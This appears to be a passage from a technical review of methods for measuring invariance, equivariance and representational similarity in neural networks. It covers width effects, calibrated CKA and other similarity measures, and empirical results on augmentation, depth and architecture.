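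Neither of them can convert the scores of different networks to a common scale. The last two latent spaces in the copying example both have a participation ratio of 147, but their scores are 0.32 and 0.63. A correction based only on the participation ratio would change both scores in the same way, so they would still differ.

Estimates of the participation ratio also depend on the number of images. With n images, the reciprocal of the estimate is too large by about 1/n, so a network with a true ratio of 476 would have an estimated ratio of about 141 with only 200 images. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) proposes an estimator for the value we would get with unlimited inputs and neurons.

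### Four networks with the same latent dimension

Kvinge and colleagues do compare models directly when their latent spaces have the same number of dimensions. They tested four ResNet-type networks, each with 2,048 latent dimensions, on 100 random images from the ImageNet test set. The group of transformations consisted of the identity and a left–right reflection. Two of the networks, a standard ResNet50 and a Big Transfer (BiT) model that used a training set of a different size, were trained on labelled images. The other two were trained without labels, one with DINO and one with SimCLR.

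SimCLR was clearly the most invariant by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, as expected, because its training objective directly rewards similar representations for an image and its reflection. DINO was less invariant than SimCLR, and its rank relative to the two supervised networks depended on which measure was used. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that a contrastive objective like SimCLR's can improve invariance, but they see no strong evidence that training without labels improves it otherwise.

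The result for SimCLR is fairly convincing because it holds for both distances and has an obvious explanation. However, the study included only one trained network for each method, so the error bars show how much the scores vary between images, not between training runs. DINO's change of position is harder to interpret because the cosine version gives better scores when M is small.

The four scores are not strictly comparable even between models of equal width. The last two latent spaces in the copying example are both 500 wide and support the same function, but one scores twice as high as the other. Among the 20 networks in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, the five with a width of 2,048 had participation ratios from 130.5 to 240.8, so networks of the same width can use it very differently. The free choice of coordinates that Cain describes also alters distances and cosines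 without changing the width.

Models don't need equal widths for their scores to be comparable. For example, copying every coordinate four times changes the width but not the normalised score. Matching widths is still a sensible precaution, mainly because networks of equal width often have similar architectures too.

Reducing every latent space to the same number of dimensions afterwards does not make their scores comparable. The usual method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions with the most variance. The latent space with 400 invariant and 100 varying coordinates has only 200 independent directions, so we could reduce it to 200 dimensions without changing any distance. Its score would still be 0.32.

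Comparisons between models can also be wrong on a different task. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* used each network in turn to simulate people's choices of the odd one out among three images, then tested whether that network fitted the simulated choices better than the others did. Sometimes another network fitted them better. Reducing every network to its 500 leading components did not remove these errors, so differences in width did not explain them. Width does distort some measures of similarity between networks, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects this distortion by null calibration.

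### Comparisons that hold up better

Following one network through training avoids most of these problems, because the architecture, the width and each coordinate's place in the network stay the same. Kvinge and colleagues did this with networks learning to classify ships in overhead photographs, scoring each one every 200 training steps for 10,000 steps. The comparison requires the same test images and group at every step, and a new value of M each time. As with comparisons between datasets, M and the unnormalised distance should appear alongside the score.

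Redundancy can also change during training. In one of the networks that Doimo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the near-copies formed gradually over about 160 passes through the training data. If some features gained more copies than others, the score would change even if each feature responded to rotation exactly as before. A change in the participation ratio would be a sign of this, but a constant ratio would not rule it out.

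We can also reasonably compare two ways of training the same architecture, because the latent dimension is the same for both. The chart with the warning about dimensions was designed for this. It shows five copies each of ResNet50, AlexNet and DenseNet121 trained with rotated images, and five of each trained without them. We can also check whether rotated training images changed the score in the same direction in all three architectures, but we can't compare the size of the change between them.

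The text accompanying this chart says that networks trained "without augmentation" had consistently lower scores, which would make them more invariant, and presents this as evidence that the scores measure what they should. That conclusion makes sense only if the networks trained with augmentation had the lower scores, so "without" is probably a mistake.

The two training methods should otherwise match as closely as possible, especially in weight decay, which influences the scale of the coordinates. In the experiments by Doimo and colleagues, near-copies did not form without weight decay or when training stopped too early. If one group of networks has more weight decay or trains for longer, its score may differ for reasons unrelated to rotation. Each method also needs several training runs, so that we can tell its effect from ordinary variation between runs.

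Scores for the final output are the best option for comparing architectures. If several networks classify images into the same classes, each output coordinate is the probability of the same class in every network, whatever the width of the latent space. Copying or stretching these coordinates would change the predictions. Kvinge and colleagues could therefore compare the softmax scores of ResNet50, AlexNet, DenseNet121 and LeViT192, a type of vision transformer, on the same ship images.

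The networks must have the same classes, not just the same number of classes. The digit networks and the ship networks in that study both have nine outputs, because the researchers left out the digit 9, which resembles an upside-down 6. But a rotated ship may be much harder to classify than a rotated digit, so a difference between the two sets of scores could come from the task rather than the network. The group of transformations must also be the same, and the scores should be reported with accuracy and typical confidence to expose classifiers that hardly respond to their input. Even then, the comparison applies only to the output, so it can't show which network's latent space would give the most invariance to a new classifier.

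## Can measures of similarity between networks get around the difference in dimension?

Some measures of similarity between networks accept latent spaces of any width, but they measure whether two spaces are alike, not whether they are equally invariant. Some of their scores also rise with width even when the networks have nothing in common, although shuffling the data can correct this.

### Similar latent spaces can differ in invariance

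Suppose network A has ten latent coordinates that describe an image's content, each with a variance of 1, and rotation changes none of them. Network B has the same ten coordinates and ten more that have no invariance, each with a variance of 0.25. If all the coordinates are uncorrelated, the linear CKA between A and B is √(10/(10 + 10 × 0.25²)), or 0.97. But A is exactly invariant, with a latent-space score of 0, while B scores 0.32, almost half of the 0.71 ceiling for a large group. The extra coordinates hardly affect CKA because it weights each direction by the square of its variance.

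Equal invariance doesn't imply similarity either. If one network encodes only an object's colour and another only its shape, both can have a latent-space score of 0. But if colour and shape are unrelated in the dataset, CKA between the two networks will be close to 0, given enough images.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests for shared invariance directly. Its method, STIR, finds pairs of inputs that one network represents almost identically, then uses CKA to check whether the other network's representations of them also match. For two ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, plain CKA overestimated how much invariance they shared. When the pairs were chosen to make the second network's representations differ as much as possible, almost no shared invariance remained.

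Similarity across a dataset is also weak evidence of how networks respond to small changes in one image. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that representations with similar global structure can have very different local geometry. It measures this local sensitivity and searches for the two distortions that best separate a set of models.

Similar outputs also don't guarantee similar latent spaces. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies a broad family of models that includes many classifiers and language models. If two of these models have the same latent dimension and exactly the same output probabilities, their latent spaces differ only by an invertible linear transformation, provided at least one model uses all of its dimensions. But the KL divergence between their outputs can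 be tiny while their latent spaces are far from linearly related, because large differences can be confined to very unlikely classes. If the models' logits differ only slightly, however, their latent spaces are guaranteed to be similar.

### Comparing relations between inputs

CKA, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and nearest-neighbour overlap all avoid matching coordinates between networks. We run the same n inputs through both networks and, within each network, compare the representations of every pair of inputs. This gives an n-by-n table for each network, whatever its width.

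CKA compares tables of dot products. RSA, which comes from neuroscience, compares tables of distances, usually by checking whether they rank the pairs of inputs in the same order. Nearest-neighbour overlap lists each input's k closest neighbours in each network and averages the share that appears in both lists.

For example, suppose the images of two ships are 3 apart in a network of width 512, and the image of a car is 9 from the first ship and 10 from the second. In a network of width 2,048, the corresponding distances are 30, 40 and 45. RSA gives a perfect score of 1 because the distances are in the same order in both networks. Nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1 is also perfect, because every image has the same closest neighbour in both. Linear CKA is 0.95, because the car is closer to the ships in the second network, relative to the distance between the ships.

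### Aligning the latent spaces

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which SEIS uses to compare maps, can also compare two networks. It finds correlations between weighted sums of one network's coordinates and weighted sums of the other's, and mean CCA is the average of these correlations. The two networks can have different widths, since the number of correlations depends on the narrower one.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* first gives the two latent spaces the same number of coordinates, either by adding zeros to the narrower one or by reducing both with principal component analysis. It then rotates one space or reorders its coordinates to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measures the remaining distance. Adding zeros changes no distances, but principal component analysis can discard information. For convolutional layers, one version allows channels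 to mix but keeps positions in the feature map fixed.

The table shows which changes of coordinates leave each measure unchanged. Adding the same vector to every representation also leaves every measure unchanged except the last one in the table.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Order of the distances | Any change that keeps this order, including those above |
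| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Each input's closest neighbours | Any change that keeps these neighbours |
| Mean CCA | Best-correlated weighted sums | Any invertible linear change |
| Shape distance with rotations | Positions after alignment | Rotation, reflection |
| Shape distance with reordering | Positions after matching units | Reordering of coordinates |

RSA's row in the table depends on which distance is used. Researchers often use correlation distance, which subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates. Rotating the latent space changes that average, so it can also change the RSA result.

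Ignoring more changes isn't always better: like whitening, mean CCA needs many more inputs than dimensions, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave.

### Why unrelated wide networks look similar

Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and each has d independent coordinates with a variance of 1. In each network's table of dot products, the n diagonal entries compare a vector with itself, so they are all about d. The other entries, roughly n² of them, average zero and have a mean square of d. If we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, but the diagonal ones add up to nd². The squared entries of either table add up to about nd² + n²d. CKA is therefore about

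nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks score 0.34 if both have width 512 and 0.67 if both have width 2,048. If one has width 512 and the other has width 2,048, they score about 0.48, the geometric mean of those two scores.

The inflation also affects networks that share only part of their signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of such networks approaches 1 as width grows. If the true CKA, measured with unlimited inputs, is c, the calculation above gives a measured CKA of (d + nc)/(d + n).

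| Width of both networks | CKA if unrelated | CKA if the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Real latent spaces vary more in some directions than in others. When the calculation allows for unequal variances, the participation ratio replaces d. For the ordinary ResNet50 in the previous section, with a ratio of 130.5, the baseline for 1,000 inputs would be about 0.12 instead of 0.67. DINOv2 Large is half as wide, but its ratio of 476.3 gives a higher baseline of 0.32. A correction based on nominal width could therefore make a comparison worse.

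Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how misleading the baseline can be. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same images. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, even after they shuffled the recordings to break the match with the images. For the magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, was about zero for shuffled data.

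Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline, which doesn't depend on width. If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore also k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with 1,000 inputs and k = 10. In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's baseline also stayed near zero at every width, but the baseline for Procrustes alignment, which fits the best rotation, rose with width.

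### The best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Chance raises this maximum, and raises it more for deeper networks because they have more pairs. Two networks with 2 layers each have 4 pairs, and two with 128 layers each have 16,384. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about one standard deviation above the average with 4 pairs and about four with 16,384. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the effect is smaller in real networks.

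Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found a large effect of this kind in speech models. They used RSA to compare how each model arranges vowels with the arrangement calculated from the recordings' acoustics. Each deep model was scored at its best layer, whereas the simple acoustic features had only one layer. They estimate that picking the best layer accounted for 46% of the deep models' advantage.

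### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects with one procedure:

1. Compute the similarity score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, so that the pairing is random, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
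4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the result is negative.

Shuffling doesn't change the geometry of either latent space, so the threshold automatically reflects their widths and participation ratios, and the number of inputs. In the table above, the threshold for width 2,048 would be slightly over 0.67, which turns the raw score of 0.75 into about 0.25, the true value. The same calculation at width 512 gives about 0.25.

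To calibrate the highest score among many layer pairs, we apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, recompute all the scores and keep the highest. Repeating this gives a threshold for the highest score. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best isn't enough, because the choice favours scores that are high by chance.

The method assumes that any input could be swapped with any other. If the dataset contains several photographs of each ship, we should move each ship's photographs as a block. Otherwise the test treats photographs of the same ship as independent evidence.

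### What survived of the claim that large models converge

Under the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models grow more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and their captions. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

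| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence in global structure largely disappears, but that models do converge on which inputs are neighbours. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is still moderate, so "disappears" is too strong for that measure. Debiased CKA supports their conclusion better. Debiasing doesn't correct for choosing the best layers, and once they corrected for that too, no trend remained. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, so only the trend with capability weakened.

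They also conclude that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that counts only very short distances, which gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. But raw scores near 1 suggest that almost no two inputs were close enough to count. That would leave both tables with little except their diagonals, so the test could miss real agreement about distances.

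The neighbourhoods are also not very local, since the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images are about 1% of the data. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that overlap for a fixed number of neighbours fell as the dataset grew, so scores are comparable only for the same number of inputs. It also found that agreement between image and text models was close to the agreement between models of the same data type for coarse categories, but not for the finer ordering within a class. The trend with capability did not extend to recent language models.

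Some measures that look different largely repeat each other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) examined a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. About 88% of the links that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The paper proposes using the set of criteria that two models meet, rather than a single score, to describe what they share.

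### A calibrated invariance score

The same idea could be applied to invariance, although this is a proposal rather than an established method. Suppose we have 50 images, each in eight orientations. We could shuffle the images within each orientation, so that each false orbit contains eight orientations of mostly different images. We would then measure the average distance from the mean of each false orbit, repeat this for 200 shuffles, and set τ to the value that only 5% of the shuffles fall below. If s is the average distance for the real orbits, the calibrated score is 1 − s/τ, or 0 if this is negative. A higher score means more invariance, unlike with G-EED.

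The constant M would no longer matter, because dividing both s and τ by M leaves their ratio unchanged. The size of the group would matter much less. A network that scored 0.25 for reflection and 0.33 for C8, half of the ceiling in each case, would get a calibrated score of about 0.5 for both. Because we shuffle within orientations, a score of zero would mean that a turned copy of an image is no closer to the original than a different image at the same angle. Almost any trained network would probably beat that standard, so we would learn little from statistical significance. To report the most invariant of several layers, we would apply each shuffle to every layer and keep the best score across layers for that shuffle.

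But this wouldn't make networks of different widths fully comparable. The four latent spaces in the previous section's copying example scored 0.50, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.63. Calibration would turn these into about 0.29, 0.29, 0.55 and 0.11, so uneven copying would still make equivalent networks look different.

### Copies, noise and the meaning of the scale

Copies cause the same difficulty for similarity measures. Linear CKA between the last two of those latent spaces is only 0.47, even with unlimited images, although each contains all the information in the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that raw linear CKA can be low for exactly aligned networks if they scale or duplicate features differently. Shuffling can't correct this, because the low score comes from real differences in geometry, not chance.

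Noise has a similar effect. Suppose a second network contains the same ten coordinates as the first, each with a variance of 1, plus ten irrelevant ones, each with a variance of 10. Linear CKA falls to 0.10, although the shared part is identical. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) faced this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they trained networks to find new solutions to a task. If they had penalised similarity measured by CKA or RSA, a network could have kept the old solution and added irrelevant activity, which can push both measures arbitrarily close to zero. They instead penalised how well a linear rule could predict the old network's activity from the new one's, since extra activity doesn't lower that score. CCA also avoids the problem.

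A calibrated zero means no more similarity than chance, but the rest of the scale has no fixed meaning. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true scale to check against, and a score of 0.4 for CKA isn't equivalent to 0.4 for nearest-neighbour overlap. Reference points can help interpret a score. In Khaous and Wisniewski's study, trained speech and audio models had a median RSA score of 0.90 against the acoustic arrangement of vowels, while simple spectral features scored 0.85 and untrained networks scored 0.50. The score for untrained networks shows that part of any similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture, not from learning. Calibration doesn't remove this part, because shuffling removes it from the baseline too. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses regression to remove the structure that comes from the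 inputs.

The choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew five of the 28 English vowel categories in their data and measured the gap between trained models and simple features on each set. The gap was 0.0545, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two such sets. Changing the number of categories had no measurable effect. By contrast, RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 or more, though they agreed less on the trained models alone.

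The title *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* is most justified for small sets. Rankings of the representations from two random draws of 14 categories had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for draws of five. A comparison based on 1,000 separate images should be more stable.

### Relative representations

Another approach gives every network the same number of coordinates. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes relative representations, which he and colleagues introduced in 2023. We choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and run them through each network. If z is the latent vector of an input and a₁, …, aₘ are the latent vectors of the anchors in the same network, its relative representation is

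r(z) = (cos(z, a₁), cos(z, a₂), …, cos(z, aₘ))

For example, if the anchors are a cat and a truck, a photograph of another cat might become (0.9, 0.1), whether the original vector had 512 coordinates or 2,048. In both networks, each coordinate now measures similarity to a particular anchor. Researchers can then connect the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training, a technique called zero-shot stitching.

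The method needs anchors that correspond across the networks, such as the same photographs, or photographs and their captions. With cosine similarity, it also assumes that the latent spaces differ only by changes that preserve angles. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, found that no single assumption of this kind suits all networks. The best measure varied with the architecture and the dataset, so they combined cosine similarity with three distance measures. On a dataset of linked scientific papers, stitched networks reached an accuracy of 0.77 with the combination and 0.53 with cosine alone. On a text dataset, the combination only matched the best single measure.

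We could compute an invariance score on relative representations, which would have the same width for all networks. But uneven copying would distort this score even more than it distorts the score on the original latent space, because the directions that dominate the latent space also dominate the similarities to the anchors. With many anchors and centred vectors of similar length, the two latent spaces that scored 0.32 and 0.63 would score about 0.17 and 0.69.

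## What have these measurements found in trained networks?

Most studies find that training on transformed images makes the last layers of a network more invariant. Their results differ on the earlier layers, on whether convolutional networks are more equivariant than transformers, and on whether size helps. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different layers and transformations.

### Augmentation

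In 2022, Kvinge and colleagues measured their ordinary and C8-equivariant digit networks over 2,000 steps of training on randomly rotated digits. The latent-space and softmax scores fell during training, so the representations at the end of the network became more invariant. The channelwise scores of the convolutional blocks hardly changed after a small jump at the start. The networks with built-in equivariance had much better channelwise scores, but the gap was much smaller in the latent space (by Euclidean distance) and at the output. Kvinge and colleagues infer that ordinary networks acquire their invariance mainly in the final layers.

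Quiroga and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 using the normalised variance. They trained a small convolutional network on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with increasingly strong rotations, shifts or changes of scale. Invariance grew mostly in the final fully connected layers. It changed only occasionally in the last convolutional layers, and by a smaller amount.

In the same year, Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on three versions of a digit dataset. In the first version, every digit was upright. In the second, they turned each digit by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and the network had to name the digit. In the third, it had to name both the digit and its rotation. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because the network would learn some invariance from the symmetry of such digits. The best-match scores for rotation were about the same for all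 three versions until late in the network.

Augmentation affected the response to shifts in earlier layers. Bruintjes and colleagues trained ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with one of four kinds of augmentation and measured its response to diagonal shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random crops, which move the object around the image, and RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of changes, raised equivariance in the middle and late layers as well as at the end. Horizontal flips had no significant effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered equivariance in the middle layers. The best-match and same-channel scores were equal throughout, so the networks did not use different channels for different positions.

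Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that augmentation helps. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In the deepest layers, the SEIS equivariance score was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without, and the invariance score was 0.41 with and 0.28 without. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. However, another experiment in the paper gives an invariance score of 0.34 for the deepest layer of ResNet-18, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why it matches neither 0.28 nor 0.41. If it came from a second network trained without augmentation, ordinary variation between training runs could be about half as large as the apparent gain in invariance.

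Schlesinger and colleagues tested a wider range of problems, training each combination of network and dataset ten times. The six tasks were classifying images, colouring greyscale photographs, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress, with each of the two physical quantities predicted on a grid and on a point cloud. None of the architectures had built-in rotation equivariance. Rotation augmentation raised the CKA between the final-layer representations of original and rotated inputs on most tasks, but not on colouring. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that colouring depends more on texture than on position. A network that recognises grass by its texture may treat it the same at any angle, without needing rotated examples.

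Data can also contain rotated examples naturally. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained convolutional networks to reconstruct fine detail in simulated turbulent flow. The equivariance error on test data fell as the number of training samples grew, even without deliberate augmentation. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall, which makes sense because eddies there point in many directions, while a wall gives the flow a preferred direction.

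### How much of the disagreement comes from the measures?

The table compares the main results on augmentation.

| Study | Transformation | Layers and measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvinge and colleagues | Multiples of 45° | Convolutional blocks, same-channel cosine | Start and end of training | Little change |
| Kvinge and colleagues | Multiples of 45° | Latent space and output, G-EED | Start and end of training | More invariance |
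| Bruintjes and colleagues | Quarter turns | All layers, best-match correlation | Rotated and upright digits | No clear change until late layers |
| Bruintjes and colleagues | Shifts | All layers, best-match correlation | With and without random crops | More equivariance from the middle onwards |
| Lin and colleagues | Small rotations, shifts and scalings | Feature maps, SEIS | With and without augmentation | More equivariance and invariance in deep layers |
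| Schlesinger and colleagues | Quarter turns; other angles for point clouds | Final layer, CKA | With and without augmentation | Higher CKA on most tasks |

The different measures give consistent results for the end of the network. CKA doesn't distinguish invariance from other kinds of equivariance, but an increase in either would raise CKA.

The type of transformation explains part of the disagreement about earlier layers. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, except for errors from image borders and downsampling, so training with random crops only has to reduce those errors. Rotation equivariance requires suitable filters, such as rotated copies of one another, which the network has to learn.

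The comparisons differ too. The digit networks that Kvinge and colleagues followed during training were all trained on rotated images, so the curves show how each network changed from its random starting point, not what augmentation contributed. Suppose the average similarity between channels starts at 0.5, stays there with augmentation, and falls to 0.3 without it. The augmented network's curve would be flat, even though its final similarity is 0.2 higher than it would have been without augmentation. Kvinge and colleagues also trained some other networks both with and without augmentation, but they compared only the filters of the digit networks and the latent spaces of the ship networks. If we correct what is probably an error in the appendix, discussed earlier, the results show that the latent spaces were more invariant with augmentation.

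The measures themselves probably explain less. The channelwise score keeps the channels in a fixed order, so it would miss a network that had learned rotated copies of its filters. But best-match scoring, which lets channels change places, didn't show a clear gain in the early or middle layers either. SEIS also keeps the channels in order, but Lin and colleagues rotated images by at most 15 degrees. An edge detector responds to much the same edges after such a small turn, so the fixed order matters less.

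This leaves open whether rotation augmentation alone makes the late convolutional layers more equivariant, since the gain that Lin and colleagues found could have come from the shifts or changes of scale. Scoring the same networks separately for each transformation would help to answer this question.

### Depth

In convolutional classifiers, equivariance usually falls with depth while invariance rises towards the final layers. In the ResNet-18 that Lin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, the SEIS equivariance score fell gradually from about 0.95 in the early layers, and the invariance score rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest. Both patterns settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

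Part of the rise in invariance may come from the feature maps shrinking with depth. The SEIS invariance score multiplies each correlation by the absolute cosine between two sets of weights on positions. If the two sets are unrelated, this cosine averages about √(2/(πd)) for d positions. In a common version of ResNet-18 for small photographs, the maps shrink from 32 by 32 positions to 4 by 4, so the cosine expected by chance rises from 0.025 to 0.20. With the equivariance scores above, the invariance expected by chance would be about 0.02 in the first layers and 0.09 to 0.12 in the deepest. This increase could account for roughly a third of the measured rise. It would affect the comparison between networks trained with and without augmentation much less, because their maps are the same size.

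The older measurements on digits agree about equivariance. In the seven-layer networks of Bruintjes and colleagues, the score for quarter turns fell with depth until global average pooling, then rose for the two datasets with rotated digits. Chance can't explain the fall, because best-match scoring tends to inflate scores for the small maps in deeper layers.

In the early and middle layers, the best-match score was much higher than the same-channel score. Bruintjes and colleagues conclude that the networks represent different orientations of a feature in different channels, rather than learning symmetrical features. Chance matches probably widen the gap between the two scores, but independent work supports the conclusion. Gruver and colleagues report that Olah and colleagues (2020) inspected neurons by hand and found rotation equivariance that had emerged without being built in.

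The pattern of invariance across layers seems to depend little on the random starting weights. Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies of their network for each dataset and type of transformation. The average invariance of each layer hardly varied between copies, though it did vary with the dataset and the transformation. They describe the pattern in untrained networks as different from the pattern after training in one place, and as quite similar in another. In their more detailed account, training changes the early convolutional layers only slightly and the late convolutional and fully connected layers more, mostly towards invariance.

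The training task also affects how much spatial information a network retains. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to classify photographs, to label every pixel (segmentation), or to do both. At the end of the shared convolutional part, the network trained on both tasks had the highest equivariance (0.54) and invariance (0.22), and the classifier scored lowest on both measures. They attribute the classifier's scores to global average pooling, which removes any penalty for putting a feature in the wrong place. When they reduced the weight of classification in the joint training, both of the jointly trained network's scores fell.

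A segmentation network also needs a decoder, which turns the compressed representation back into a full-sized map. In the SEIS paper's results, equivariance fell with depth in a plain decoder but recovered in a U-Net, which has connections that bring in detailed maps from earlier layers. The recovery therefore probably comes from these connections rather than from decoding itself, though the paper's abstract describes it more generally as a tendency of later decoder layers.

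### Convolutional networks and transformers

In the largest survey, Gruver and colleagues (2022) measured the local equivariance error of 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. An MLP-Mixer divides an image into patches, as a transformer does, but combines them with fully connected layers. They found no significant difference in shift equivariance between convolutional networks and the other two types at equal test accuracy. They saw the same trend for rotation and shearing.

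A year later, Bruintjes and colleagues found that convolutional networks were more equivariant than a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. They compared EfficientNet-B6, EfficientNet-B7, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 with these two models, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The transformer and the Mixer scored lower for shifts in the early and middle layers, and for quarter turns throughout the intermediate layers.

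These findings are compatible because Gruver and colleagues measured class probabilities and Bruintjes and colleagues measured feature maps. The transformer that Bruintjes and colleagues tested had the highest rotation score of all six networks after global pooling. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 had the highest scores in the intermediate layers but the lowest in the final part, so equivariance in the middle of a network is a poor guide to invariance at its end.

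Comparing intermediate layers under shifts may also favour convolutional networks because their grids are finer. Bruintjes and colleagues moved images diagonally by 1 to 32 pixels. A common vision transformer uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so only 2 of these 32 shifts move the image by a whole number of patches. In a convolutional layer that has reduced the image's width and height to a quarter, 8 of the 32 shifts move the feature map by a whole number of positions. Later convolutional layers have coarser grids and lose this advantage.

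Quarter turns map any square grid onto itself, so grid size doesn't explain the difference for those rotations. Chance matches would also favour the transformer's small maps over the large maps of an early convolutional layer. But the two EfficientNets also had low rotation scores before pooling, so the difference isn't simply between convolutional networks and the rest.

Lin and colleagues compared architectures again in 2026, using networks trained on ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last two columns of the table give values calculated from the formula above for unrelated weights, using the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

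| Network | Equivariance, first to last layer | Invariance near the end | Positions in the last layer | Invariance expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94 to 0.51 | 0.14 | 49 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.44 to 0.47, with a peak of 0.59 | 0.03–0.06 | 196 | 0.03 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 0.09 | 196 | 0.03 |

EfficientNet-B0 had the highest invariance of the convolutional networks, at 0.28. The transformer's invariance was only slightly above chance, which suggests that its patch representations were barely invariant to these transformations. Chance also accounts for part of the gap between ResNet-101 and the transformer, since the ResNet's last layer has a quarter as many positions. The scores exclude the transformer's class token, an extra vector that many transformers use for classification, so the network could still have been invariant at its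 output.

The transformer's equivariance depended partly on positional encodings, which represent each patch's position. When Lin and colleagues removed the encodings, shuffled them or replaced them with noise, the average equivariance score fell from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47. They did not retrain the network after these changes, so the drop may show only that a network trained with positional encodings works poorly without them. A transformer trained without them might still learn equivariance.

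### Size and training method

The two older studies also seem to conflict on how network size affects equivariance. Bruintjes and colleagues trained WideResNet-40 on CIFAR-10 with one, two, four or eight times as many channels per layer. The intermediate layers of the narrower networks were more equivariant to shifts. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that a small network benefits from representing images efficiently. Gruver and colleagues found that the outputs of larger vision transformers and larger EfficientNets were more equivariant to shifts.

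The results again depend on where in the network invariance is measured. In the final part, the WideResNets all reached about the same invariance, whatever their width. The experiments also varied different things, since the WideResNets were widened on a fixed set of small photographs, whereas a larger member of a model family trained on ImageNet may also be deeper or use larger images.

Gruver and colleagues found that training could matter more than designs meant to prevent aliasing. One such design, BlurPool, blurs feature maps before downsampling. It reduced the shift error of ResNet-50, but a larger model, more training data or a better training method could reduce it more. ResNeXt-50, which is almost identical to ResNet-50, also improved considerably with an updated training method or with pretraining on many additional images.

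The updated method relied heavily on CutMix and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Neither has an obvious connection to shifts, and CutMix had lowered the middle-layer score in the experiment with ResNet-44. The method changed several things at once, so the improvement doesn't show that CutMix itself helps.

### Does equivariance go with accuracy?

Gruver and colleagues found that lower shift error correlated strongly with higher ImageNet accuracy across their 410 models. The correlation doesn't show that equivariance causes accuracy, since larger models and better training methods tend to improve both.

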